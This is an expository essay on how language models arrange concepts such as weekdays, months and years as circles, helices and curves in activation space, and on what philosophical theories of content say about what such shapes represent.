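# Structural Representation and the Content of Circles, Helices and Other Feature Manifolds in Neural Networks

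## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights. It turns each input into long lists of numbers, and for some concepts those lists, plotted as points, form recognisable shapes. Days of the week, numbers and years, for example, form circles, helices or curves. A feature manifold is a curve or surface of this kind, with the values of one concept spread out along it. Whether it represents anything, and if so what, is partly a question about networks and partly an old philosophical question about what makes one thing stand for another.

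The days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the weekday names in calendar order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reconstructed the shape in three models. They took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", swapped in each of the seven days, recorded the model's internal state, and averaged the recordings for each day. This gave seven points in a high-dimensional space, and the shortest closed route through them follows calendar order. The models learned this order from predicting text.

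The loop may represent the week, as seems obvious, or it may represent the order of seven words, a pattern in how people use those words, or nothing beyond its seven points. Each point is ambiguous too, since Monday's could stand for the day, the word "Monday", or one position in a cycle of seven. A curve drawn through the seven points also passes through positions that belong to no weekday name. Gupta and colleagues argue that in their models these in-between positions stand for nothing.

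### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the network as layers of connected units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An activation is the value a neuron takes for a given input, and the term also covers the whole list of values at one layer. That list gives the coordinates of one point in activation space. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Gupta and colleagues' study, has 32 layers, and each point has 4,096 coordinates.

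Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state after a layer as the sum of the state before it, the output of an attention module that moves information between tokens, and the output of a second module that transforms the information at each token separately. This running total is called the residual stream, and the weekday loop lies in it. Information that an early layer adds to the stream, such as which day the sentence mentions, stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

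A direction is a line through activation space along which a feature is said to be more or less present. An activation's projection is how far it lies along that line. To calculate it, one multiplies the activation and the direction, which are both lists of numbers, entry by entry and adds up the products. A single activation has projections onto thousands of directions. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one activation can lie far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and "Matterhorn" together.

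Researchers mostly read activations with two tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some property from activations, using inputs for which they already know the answer. It computes *w*·*h* + *b* for an activation *h*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, so that *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* holds the dictionary and *z* is a list of coefficients. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty keeps most coefficients at zero. Researchers then name each dictionary entry, usually from the inputs that activate it most. This is direction labelling, which assigns content to one direction or entry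 at a time. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping entries that point in similar directions.

Reading an activation is different from changing one. In steering, researchers change a network's activations during a run, often by adding a direction to them, and watch how the output changes. A probe for Monday does not necessarily supply the direction to add if one wants more Monday. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose one re-describes activation space by applying an invertible matrix *A* to every activation. An added direction *v* must then become *Av*, while a probe's weights *w* must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of *A* to give the same readings. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently, so identifying one with the other takes an extra assumption about distances and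 angles.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Engels and colleagues split it into the claims that every representation in a large language model lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a small number of these representations. Barez and colleagues write the sum as *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature for the input. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best description of only some. The success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders supports the weak version. Barez and colleagues list a growing set of counterexamples to the strong version, including circles,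 and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

A circle conflicts with the first of Engels and colleagues' claims but not the second. If seven evenly spaced points on a circle represent the days of the week, projecting them onto the line through the centre and Monday puts Tuesday on Sunday, Wednesday on Saturday, and Thursday on Friday. Other lines keep the seven points apart, but no line keeps every pair of consecutive days adjacent, because the days form a cycle and any order along a line has a first and a last point. The circle needs a plane. It can still be one term in the sum if that term has two dimensions, and Engels and colleagues are willing to call the weekday circle linear in this looser sense.

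Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently, in a way that bears more directly on content. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from that sum to within a small error. Suppose there are *m* possible features and at most *k* of them are active at once. On the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but the number must grow almost with the square of *k* if the decoding has to be linear. In both cases the features can far outnumber the neurons, which is known as superposition. A network might therefore represent information linearly even though its next layer cannot easily recover it, so it matters whether an experiment has established linear representation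 or linear accessibility.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work on the inside, call the things they look for "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word can mean either a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces both uses through two founding papers of the field. In one of them, Olah and co-authors write that features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but they also describe neurons that detect "dog related features", which are properties of the dog.

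The habit persists in work that defines its terms carefully. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. Garg and colleagues define it as a function from texts to numbers, which exists independently of any language model.

Philosophers call the internal state or structure that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The content determines when the vehicle is accurate and when it is mistaken. On a paper map, the ink is the vehicle and the territory is the content. Neural network researchers can easily confuse the two because they usually find a direction through the inputs that activate it and then name it after those inputs. Calling a direction "the Monday direction" makes its content seem already settled.

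Three of the questions about the week concern vehicles, namely which layers contain the loop, whether it is a continuous ring or seven separate clusters, and whether the whole shape or each point does the representing. The fourth, whether the loop stands for days or for words, concerns content. Answering the first three does not settle the fourth, because vehicles need not share the properties of what they represent, just as the word "long" is short. Some philosophers hold that a structural correspondence, a match between the relations among vehicles and the relations among the things they represent, can help to determine content, but that is a substantive theory and needs an argument.

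### The disjunction problem

A frog snaps at both flies and bees. The simplest theory of content is the causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If the same state of the frog's nervous system triggers the snap every time, then on this theory, as Millière and Buckner point out, the state represents flies-or-bees rather than just flies, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

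Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. It is called the "disjunction problem" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, one can always take the content to be a disjunction of all the causes ("either this or that"). A causal theorist needs a principled reason to count some causes and leave out others, and the entry reports no agreement on one.

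Content is determinate when there is a fact about which of several rival assignments is right. In a frog's pond, the flies, the food and the small dark moving things are largely the same objects, so a list of past causes can't show which of them the frog's state represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says a theory has an indeterminacy problem when it permits several contents where science and common sense call for one. Its example is a kind of neuron whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. The rival contents also include different stages of the causal chain, such as the fly, the light it reflects and the pattern that light makes on the retina. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat choosing among these stages as a separate problem, and reserve the name "hard problem" for solving both problems together.

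Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the argument to machine learning. An internal state may correlate with many things at once, and we can't tell from the correlation which of them the state is about. For example, "Friday" names both a day and Robinson Crusoe's companion. If both uses put a model's activation near the same spot on the weekday loop, a purely causal theory makes the content of that spot Friday-or-Crusoe's-companion. The causal chain is also longer than the frog's, because any influence actual Fridays have on a model that learns only from text comes through what people wrote.

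The word "determinate" has a second sense in philosophy, which will matter for the points between weekdays. A property is determinate in this second sense when it is a specific form of a more general property, as scarlet is a specific colour. This sense does not concern rival assignments, so a state that represents something merely as coloured, and as no particular colour, can still have fully determinate content in the first sense.

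### Three demands on an account of content

A good account should choose among rival contents. If it fits fly, food and small dark moving thing equally well, it does not yet determine what the frog's state represents. How strictly to apply this requirement is disputed. Bergman (2024) argues that some indeterminacy is acceptable, and tries to work out how much and of what kind. That seems reasonable where no explanation depends on the difference. Indeterminacy would be hard to excuse in the case of the week, because a model that represents days is quite different from one that represents only words about days.

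A theory of content should also allow for error. Many philosophers think that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows why a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, cannot allow for this. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper has now caused a "cat" state, so on the crude theory the state's content is cat-or-crumpled-paper, and the person has made no mistake. Identifying the causes that determine content therefore also means excluding the ones that don't. The usual remedy appeals to function, meaning what a state is for, given the history that selected it. Millière and Buckner count the training of a network as a history of this kind. Function allows for error, but it need not settle exactly what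 a state represents, since a frog's state may be for catching flies, or food, or small dark moving things.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves error out of its criteria for being a representation, on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at some task. But that argument is about which states count as representations. An account that assigns a content to a state must still specify when the state misrepresents.

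Finally, the account should help explain what the system does. Millière and Buckner show how one might check this, building on criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. Their example is grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers first train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information. Researchers then remove only that information. If the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using it. Experiments of this kind have impaired agreement.

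The last step uses the model's mistakes. When the model wrongly produces a plural verb for a singular subject, researchers check whether the probe outputs "plural". If it does, they push the activation towards "singular". If the model then produces the correct verb, that is fairly good evidence that it erred because an internal state misrepresented the subject's number. Millière and Buckner add that the test presupposes a theory of what the state is for, since otherwise the state might be only one link in a causal chain.

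One could run the same test on the days of the week. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) asks language models questions such as "What is three days after Sunday?" Suppose a model incorrectly answers "Thursday", and its activation for "Sunday" lies at Monday's place on the loop. Moving the activation to Sunday's place should then change the answer to "Wednesday". This result would link the loop to the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It would not show whether the point represents the day or the word, because the answer should be "Wednesday" on either reading.

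## Concepts encoded as circles, helices and curves

Talking about Monday's place on the loop assumes that there is a loop and that each day has one place on it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives a mathematical definition that makes this exact. It treats a concept as a set of values with some notion of which values are close together, such as a line for time, or a plane or sphere for places. A map φ assigns each value *z* a point φ(*z*) in activation space. If φ is continuous and assigns different points to different values, the set of all these points is a feature manifold. Under mild conditions, the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so one could be bent and stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. An interval of values becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet.

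On this definition, the week's manifold is seven separate points if the concept's only values are the seven days. It is a loop only if the concept also has values between the days, such as times. Usage is often looser. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie, and they leave open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

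A feature manifold, as the term is used here, is the arrangement of a concept's different values relative to one another. Some researchers also use "manifold" for a cluster: Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, call the cloud of points that one word produces across many sentences a "point-cloud manifold". The cloud for "Monday", for example, shows how context moves a single value. These clouds can be wide. In web text, Gupta and colleagues found that a typical activation for a day lay 0.65 ring radii from that day's average, while the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart. Most of this scatter arose because the preceding text shifted all seven days in the same way.

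A feature manifold differs from the subspace that contains it. A circle is one-dimensional, since a single number fixes a position on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane. A helix, which some language models use to represent numbers, is also one-dimensional but requires a three-dimensional space. The plane containing a circle also includes points inside and outside the circle that do not correspond to any value of the concept. Finding the plane therefore does not determine the shape, because the same plane could contain a circle, a spiral or seven points in scrambled order.

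### When a feature needs more than one dimension

A plane might also hold nothing more than two unrelated directions. Engels and colleagues devised a test to exclude this case. Suppose each input on which a feature is active gives a point in a plane, and one may rotate and shift the axes freely. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes gives coordinates *a* and *b* that meet either of two conditions:

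- The coordinates are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). The plane then holds two separate features. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The points are a mixture, with some share of them on a line and the rest elsewhere. The plane then holds features that never occur together. Their example is a code that gives each breed of dog an axis of its own.

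A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes meets either condition. A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible. Whichever way the axes point, when one coordinate is at its maximum the other must be zero, so the two are never independent, and no line meets the circle at more than two points.

Real activations fit such conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The separability index is *S* = min *I*(*a*; *b*), where *I* is the mutual information, or how many bits one coordinate supplies about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A low value means that the feature nearly splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any thin band across the plane can catch:

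*M*<sub>ε</sub> = max *P*( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²] ).

Here *f* is a point, *v* and *c* fix the band's angle and position, and ε, set to 0.1, fixes its width relative to the spread of the points. A high value suggests a mixture.

Under the strict definition, the week would not be irreducible if each day were a single exact point, because a line through any two days would contain two-sevenths of the distribution, making the distribution a mixture. Real activations spread out around each day, which lowers the mixture index, and Engels and colleagues note that points between the days would lower it further. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a continuous ring is more irreducible than seven tight clusters.

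Irreducibility is also a narrower property than being a feature manifold. A sheet that lays out latitude and longitude satisfies Modell's definition, yet it is reducible if the two coordinates are independent. Both indices are purely statistical. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on how swapping parts of a model's activations affects its answers, but set it aside because it requires a particular set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search.

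### How the calendar circles came to light

For their search, Engels and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and trained their own for three layers of Mistral 7B. Each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, so one entry can't represent a circle. Two entries could span the circle's plane, but nearly every point would then need both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected a dictionary to learn many entries spread around the plane, with neighbouring entries pointing in similar directions.

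They therefore grouped entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from its entries alone, then inspected the result by eye and measured it with the two indices. Besides the weekday circles, they found circles of the months in both models and of the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, all in order. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, ranked by a score that combined both indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the indices were combined in a second way, the days and years stayed near the top but the months came 105th.

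The ranking shows that the indices can pick out shapes Engels and colleagues had already recognised by eye, but not that irreducible features are common or that most of them are intelligible. The researchers were unsure why they had not found more interpretable examples, and acknowledged that their grouping method might be too weak.

Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to doubt the grouping. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined how the dictionaries represented known shapes. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a few entries span the shape's subspace and are all active for every value. These entries may be almost at right angles to each other. In the opposite case, tiling, each entry responds to its own stretch of the shape, and entries for neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions. The trained dictionaries fell between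 the two, with many partly redundant entries per shape. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, recurring every ten years, while others followed the decade.

They then took the three best entries for each of three shapes (days, colours and temperatures) and compared five ways of regrouping them. Measures of which entries tend to be active together recovered the three groups, but cosine similarity did not. The test used only nine entries, but the argument behind it is general. That Engels and colleagues found few other shapes is therefore weak evidence that such shapes are rare.

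### Distances along the shape

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a theory in which distances on a loop, such as the one with the days in order, are meaningful. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance *d* between any two of them. For dates of the year, for instance, the distance is the number of days apart, going the shorter way round. They scale every activation for the feature to length one, so that only its direction matters, and adopt two hypotheses.

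The first is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously, so the directions have the concept's topology. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows: cos(φ(*z*), φ(*z*′)) = *g*(*d*(*z*, *z*′)²), with *g* decreasing at zero.

They prove from these two hypotheses that a path along the manifold has the same length as the matching path through the concept, up to a constant scale factor. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for a small step is about −2*g*′(0)*d*². Each small step on the manifold is therefore about √(−2*g*′(0)) times the matching step in the concept, and adding up small steps extends this to whole paths. The scale factor depends only on the slope of *g* at zero.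 The result applies only to distances along the manifold, since a straight line across a loop may be short even when the values at its ends are far apart.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, dates and years. For colours and dates they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns each text into one list of 3,072 numbers, and for years they used Engels and colleagues' activations from GPT-2. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, though distances along the loop matched distances on the wheel only weakly. Dates also formed a loop, and distances along it had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the calendar year.

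The years lay along an open curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with log(2019 − year), its correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99 (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

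Both scales put the years in the same order and give the same topology, so only the distances can distinguish them. Testing distances therefore tells us more than observing that the years form a curve. However, Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed on the same data, and a theory is hard to refute with one concept if researchers can revise the metric until it fits. The theory makes a proposed metric testable, but researchers still have to propose one. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult for a concept like emotion, and that a model's own notion of distance may not match any human understanding of the concept.

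Engels and colleagues had plotted each calendar circle in the two dimensions where it was clearest, usually those with the second and third most variation. The first dimension tracked how strongly the feature was present, which corresponded to the circle's radius, so they suggested thinking of the whole figure as a cone. Modell and colleagues removed differences in strength by scaling the Mistral 7B activations to length one, then plotted days and months in three dimensions. The points still went round in order, but the loop also rose and fell through the third dimension. "Loop" is therefore a safer description than "circle", though even "loop" is misleading for the years, because nothing joins 1999 to 1900.

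This bending may be useful to the network. Each layer relies heavily on weighted sums of the activations it receives. If a concept's values lie along a simple arc, a weighted sum can recover the value but little else. A curve that winds through more dimensions lets weighted sums recover other functions of the value. In Llama 2-7b, Modell found a curve for the release dates of songs, films and books from which weighted sums could recover both the year and roughly which decade a work came from.

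### Where each method builds the shape in

These shapes are not visible in the raw lists of numbers, so researchers most often reveal them with principal component analysis (PCA). As *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains, the first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. PCA uses no labels, so it cannot impose calendar order. Its leading components do, however, reflect whatever varies most in the chosen sentences, so researchers usually use templates in which little besides the concept changes. When Gupta and colleagues varied the clock time as well as the day, the first component followed the time, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third.

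PCA can also create curves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), citing work by Shinn, explains that PCA can produce wave patterns from data that contain no oscillation, because the data change smoothly over time or space. Plotting half a wave against a full wave gives a U. A U-shaped plot of the years is therefore good evidence that neighbouring years have similar activations, but the bend may not be evidence of anything more. A flat plot can also hide part of a shape. GPT-2's vectors for token position form a helix, which looks like a circle when seen end-on.

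Supervised methods use labels and assign them a target shape. To change a model's activations along the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe", a linear map that sends the activations for each day as close as possible to one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle. To limit overfitting, they first reduced the activations to five principal components. The map still has five adjustable weights to match seven target values for each coordinate, so it could bring the average activations for the seven days fairly close to many other arrangements. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a circle here. PCA provides better evidence, because it uses no labels and also shows a circle at many layers.

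*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2026) describes a method that requires the researcher to specify a shape by giving the distance that should separate any two labels. For a circle, this is the straight-line distance between two points on the circumference. The method then looks for a linear map *W* that makes the distances between mapped activations match these targets, and measures the mismatch, called stress, on held-out activations. Researchers can compare candidate shapes by their stress.

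One study compared seven candidate shapes in models from three families. Dates of the year fitted a circle best, and how often an activity recurs, from daily to every six years, fitted a logarithmic line. Shuffled labels fitted far worse, so the method does not find shapes in arbitrary data. Rival shapes often scored so closely that ranking them took 500 rounds of resampling. The logarithmic result may partly reflect the labels, which were spaced logarithmically. The best shape also depended on the question. Given the same birthdays, the activations at the end of the prompt fitted a circle when the question was about order and separate clusters when it was about seasons. The method tests only shapes that researchers propose, so the true shape might not be among the seven.

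With both methods, the shape may be mixed up with other information, because an activation carries much more than the concept of interest. Modell's Manifold Probe is meant to handle this. It models each activation as φ(*z*) + η, where η stands for everything else in the input. The probe first finds functions of *z* that a weighted sum of the activation's components predicts well. It then finds the direction that goes with each function and adds the results together to estimate φ. The researcher does not have to specify a shape, such as a circle or a line, in advance. This method produced the release-date curve from 29,503 works, and moving activations along the curve changed the release years that the model gave.

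This method makes weaker assumptions, but it still makes several. The researcher supplies the labels and their range, builds the functions from smooth pieces, and penalises sharp bends, with the strength of the penalty set from the data. The method also assumes that *z* is independent of everything in η. That is doubtful for release dates, since musical styles, artists' names and subjects all change over the decades. The average activation for 1975 can therefore include whatever else was typical of that year, such as disco, and the estimated curve may partly reflect those things rather than the date.

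The shape of a fitted curve depends most on the fitting method when a concept has few values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reduced activations from Llama 3.1 8B to 64 principal components, averaged those for questions with the same correct answer, and fitted a cubic spline, a chain of simple curves joined smoothly end to end, through the averages. Gupta and colleagues fitted a spline through their seven weekday averages and required it to form a closed loop.

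A closed spline can pass through the average activations for the seven weekdays in any order. The shortest of the 360 possible closed routes follows the calendar order, which is a discovery about the model. But the researcher chooses the path between the points, since seven straight segments or countless other smooth curves would fit the averages equally well. With 365 dates, the points are close enough together to leave little freedom, but no average constrains the curve between Monday and Tuesday. Evidence about that stretch has to come from other inputs, or from setting the model's activations to points along it and observing the model's behavior.

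## Labelling one direction at a time

Most interpretability research assigns meanings to single directions, not to loops. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) calls this direction labelling "neuron labeling". Researchers can use the method without taking a philosophical position, but it becomes a theory of content if they take the labels to be everything the network represents.

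On one version of the theory, a direction represents whatever its activating inputs have in common. If the sentences whose activations lie furthest along a direction all mention Monday, the direction represents Monday. On another version, a direction represents whatever a probe reads from it. This version suits the definition of a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which Garg and colleagues use.

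The versions can label different directions, because the direction that stores a feature can differ from the one that reads it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the storage directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, yet probes recover both features perfectly. This works because the cat probe is at right angles to the storage direction for "happy", and the happy probe is at right angles to the one for "cat". "The cat direction" could therefore mean the direction that stores "cat" or the one that reads it.

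Labelling is attractive because researchers can test each label separately and the method scales to dictionaries with millions of entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* also gives a philosophical account on which a model gains conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions. But the first version of labelling has the same problems as the causal theory. Sentences about Monday share a day, a word and often the start of a working week, so a direction that responds to them could be labelled with any of these.

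*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows a different weakness in the probe version. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line holds. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to account for 95% of their variation. Yet a linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, which could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a single line.

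### The week on one axis

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart, and a day *n* steps after Monday has projection cos(2π*n*/7) on the Monday axis. The table gives each day's projection on the Monday axis, on the axis at right angles to it, and on the Monday axis turned 10 degrees towards Tuesday.

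| Day | Monday axis | Axis at right angles | Monday axis turned by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
| Tuesday | 0.623 | 0.782 | 0.750 |
| Wednesday | −0.223 | 0.975 | −0.050 |
| Thursday | −0.901 | 0.434 | −0.812 |
| Friday | −0.901 | −0.434 | −0.963 |
| Saturday | −0.223 | −0.975 | −0.388 |
| Sunday | 0.623 | −0.782 | 0.478 |

Someone labelling the Monday axis will write "Monday" if they use only the input with the largest projection, or "Sunday, Monday or Tuesday" if they include every day with a projection above 0.5. They would label the opposite end "Thursday or Friday". Each of the seven days has a different projection on the perpendicular axis, but they are out of calendar order: from highest to lowest, they are Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday and Saturday.

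One could argue from these numbers that labelling directions one at a time misses what the circle represents. The axes are arbitrary, since any rotated pair spans the same plane. Their labels are disjunctive, and no label records that Tuesday follows Monday, although the order of the days is the most striking fact about the shape.

### Are the axes arbitrary?

Within the plane, the choice of axes is arbitrary. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) write a concept's contribution to an activation as *m* = *zD*, where *D* lists the axes and *z* the coordinates along them. For any rotation *Q*, *zD* = (*zQ*ᵀ)(*QD*), so changing the axes and coordinates together leaves the point where it is. They conclude that the basic unit is the subspace, not any set of axes for it. For the days of the week, if day *i* has coordinates *c*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ, rotating the axes changes these coordinates,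 but *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ + *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ still equals cos(2π(*i* − *j*)/7), so the separation between any two days stays the same.

Axes can also be chosen because they are easy to read. Modell used Varimax, a standard method that rotates axes until each has a few large values and many near zero. It brought out the decades in the release-date curve, and it turned 32 features of places in the United States into features that picked out many individual states. The rotation made these divisions easier to see, but weighted sums could already have picked them out. Varimax doesn't favour any rotation when the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, because it compares sums of the coordinates' fourth powers, and these equal 21/4 at every rotation.

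In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a better reason to think that some directions are privileged. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a dictionary of *M*, and the inputs thoroughly cover each combination of *K* features. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with *K* or fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary has to use at least 2*K* features for some inputs. They illustrate this with a vocabulary that has a word for "sidewalktree" but none for "tree". To describe a tree alone, a speaker would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk.

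Peng and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on two embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. So the directions in a sparse dictionary are not, in general, specific to one training run.

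But the uniqueness theorem does not cover a flat ring once inputs combine two or more features. It assumes that any 2*K* directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, where *K* is the largest number of features an input combines. Seven day directions in one plane break this assumption, because Wednesday's direction is a weighted sum of Monday's and Tuesday's. Seven separate states, each with a dimension of its own, could satisfy it.

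Bhalla and colleagues find a corresponding pattern in practice. Individual directions agreed only weakly across their different kinds of sparse autoencoder, but when they compared only inputs from one known manifold, the coordinates that the autoencoders gave to its points agreed strongly. They suggest that the autoencoders differ because many sets of directions can cover the same shape equally well. This could fit with Peng and colleagues' result if the 30% of directions without lasting matches came mostly from curved concepts, but that is a guess. At least for the week, the charge of arbitrariness is correct if the ring is flat.

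### Disjunctive labels and the missing order

The objection that the labels are disjunctive is much weaker. Two days have exactly the same projection only when the axis passes through one of the seven days, and only seven lines in the plane do that. Turning the axis by 10 degrees removes every tie in the table. The response is still graded, but a threshold can turn it into a clean label. On the Monday axis only Monday scores above 0.8, and the same threshold works for each of the other days on its own axis, so seven directions in one plane can carry seven clean labels.

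Trained dictionaries come fairly close to this. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around the weekday loop and coloured each point by the dictionary entry that activated most strongly. The entries were selective for individual days, though the boundaries between their regions depended on the type of autoencoder.

A disjunctive label is also not necessarily a defect. "Tuesday or Sunday" picks out the days one step from Monday, "Wednesday or Saturday" the days two steps away, and "Thursday or Friday" the days three steps away. The Monday axis tracks a single property, closeness to Monday in the weekly cycle. Its label looks disjunctive only if the labeller can name the days but not the distances between them.

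The labels also omit the order of the days, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a network arranged the days around the circle alphabetically (Friday, Monday, Saturday and so on). Seven thresholded directions would still separate the days and would receive the same seven labels, so the labels can't distinguish this network from one that uses calendar order.

One reply is to label the two axes differently, as the cosine and sine of a day's position in the week. Tuesday is then (0.623, 0.782) and Sunday (0.623, −0.782), and each day adds 51.4 degrees to the angle. The angle could equally be measured from Thursday instead of Monday, but that is no more worrying than the choice of Greenwich for longitude, which doesn't make any statement about a ship's position false. The labels carry the calendar order only as a pair, because the days don't fall in that order along either axis alone.

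Another reply is to keep the seven day labels and add the relations between them afterwards. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show in *The Shape of Beliefs* that a family of probes can supply such relations. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, so that the model came to predict further numbers with the same average. They trained linear probes to recognise nine possible averages, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes were 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last.

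Each probe picked out only one average, but neighbouring probes pointed in similar directions, and their similarity changed smoothly with the distance between averages. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400. They argue that probes for unrelated classes, such as cats, dogs and horses, would not vary smoothly in this way. In the idealised week, Monday's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.623 with Tuesday's and −0.223 with Wednesday's, so the calendar order can be recovered from the seven directions even though no label includes it.

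This supports labelling as a method but casts doubt on it as a theory of what the network represents. If the similarity between Monday's direction and Tuesday's is part of how the network represents the week, then a relation between vehicles has content, and labels for single directions leave that content out. A defender of the theory can reply that the similarity is a fact about the vehicles and represents nothing. The network might store the order of the days in its weights, as a table from each day to the next, and the ring might be a by-product of training. The order missing from the labels is therefore an objection to the theory only if the network uses the order in the ring.

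### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

In practice, researchers label whatever entries a dictionary contains. The dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained fell between capturing a shape with a few entries and tiling it with many. In this state, which they call dilution, several redundant entries respond to every patch of the shape, and the group of active entries changes gradually along it.

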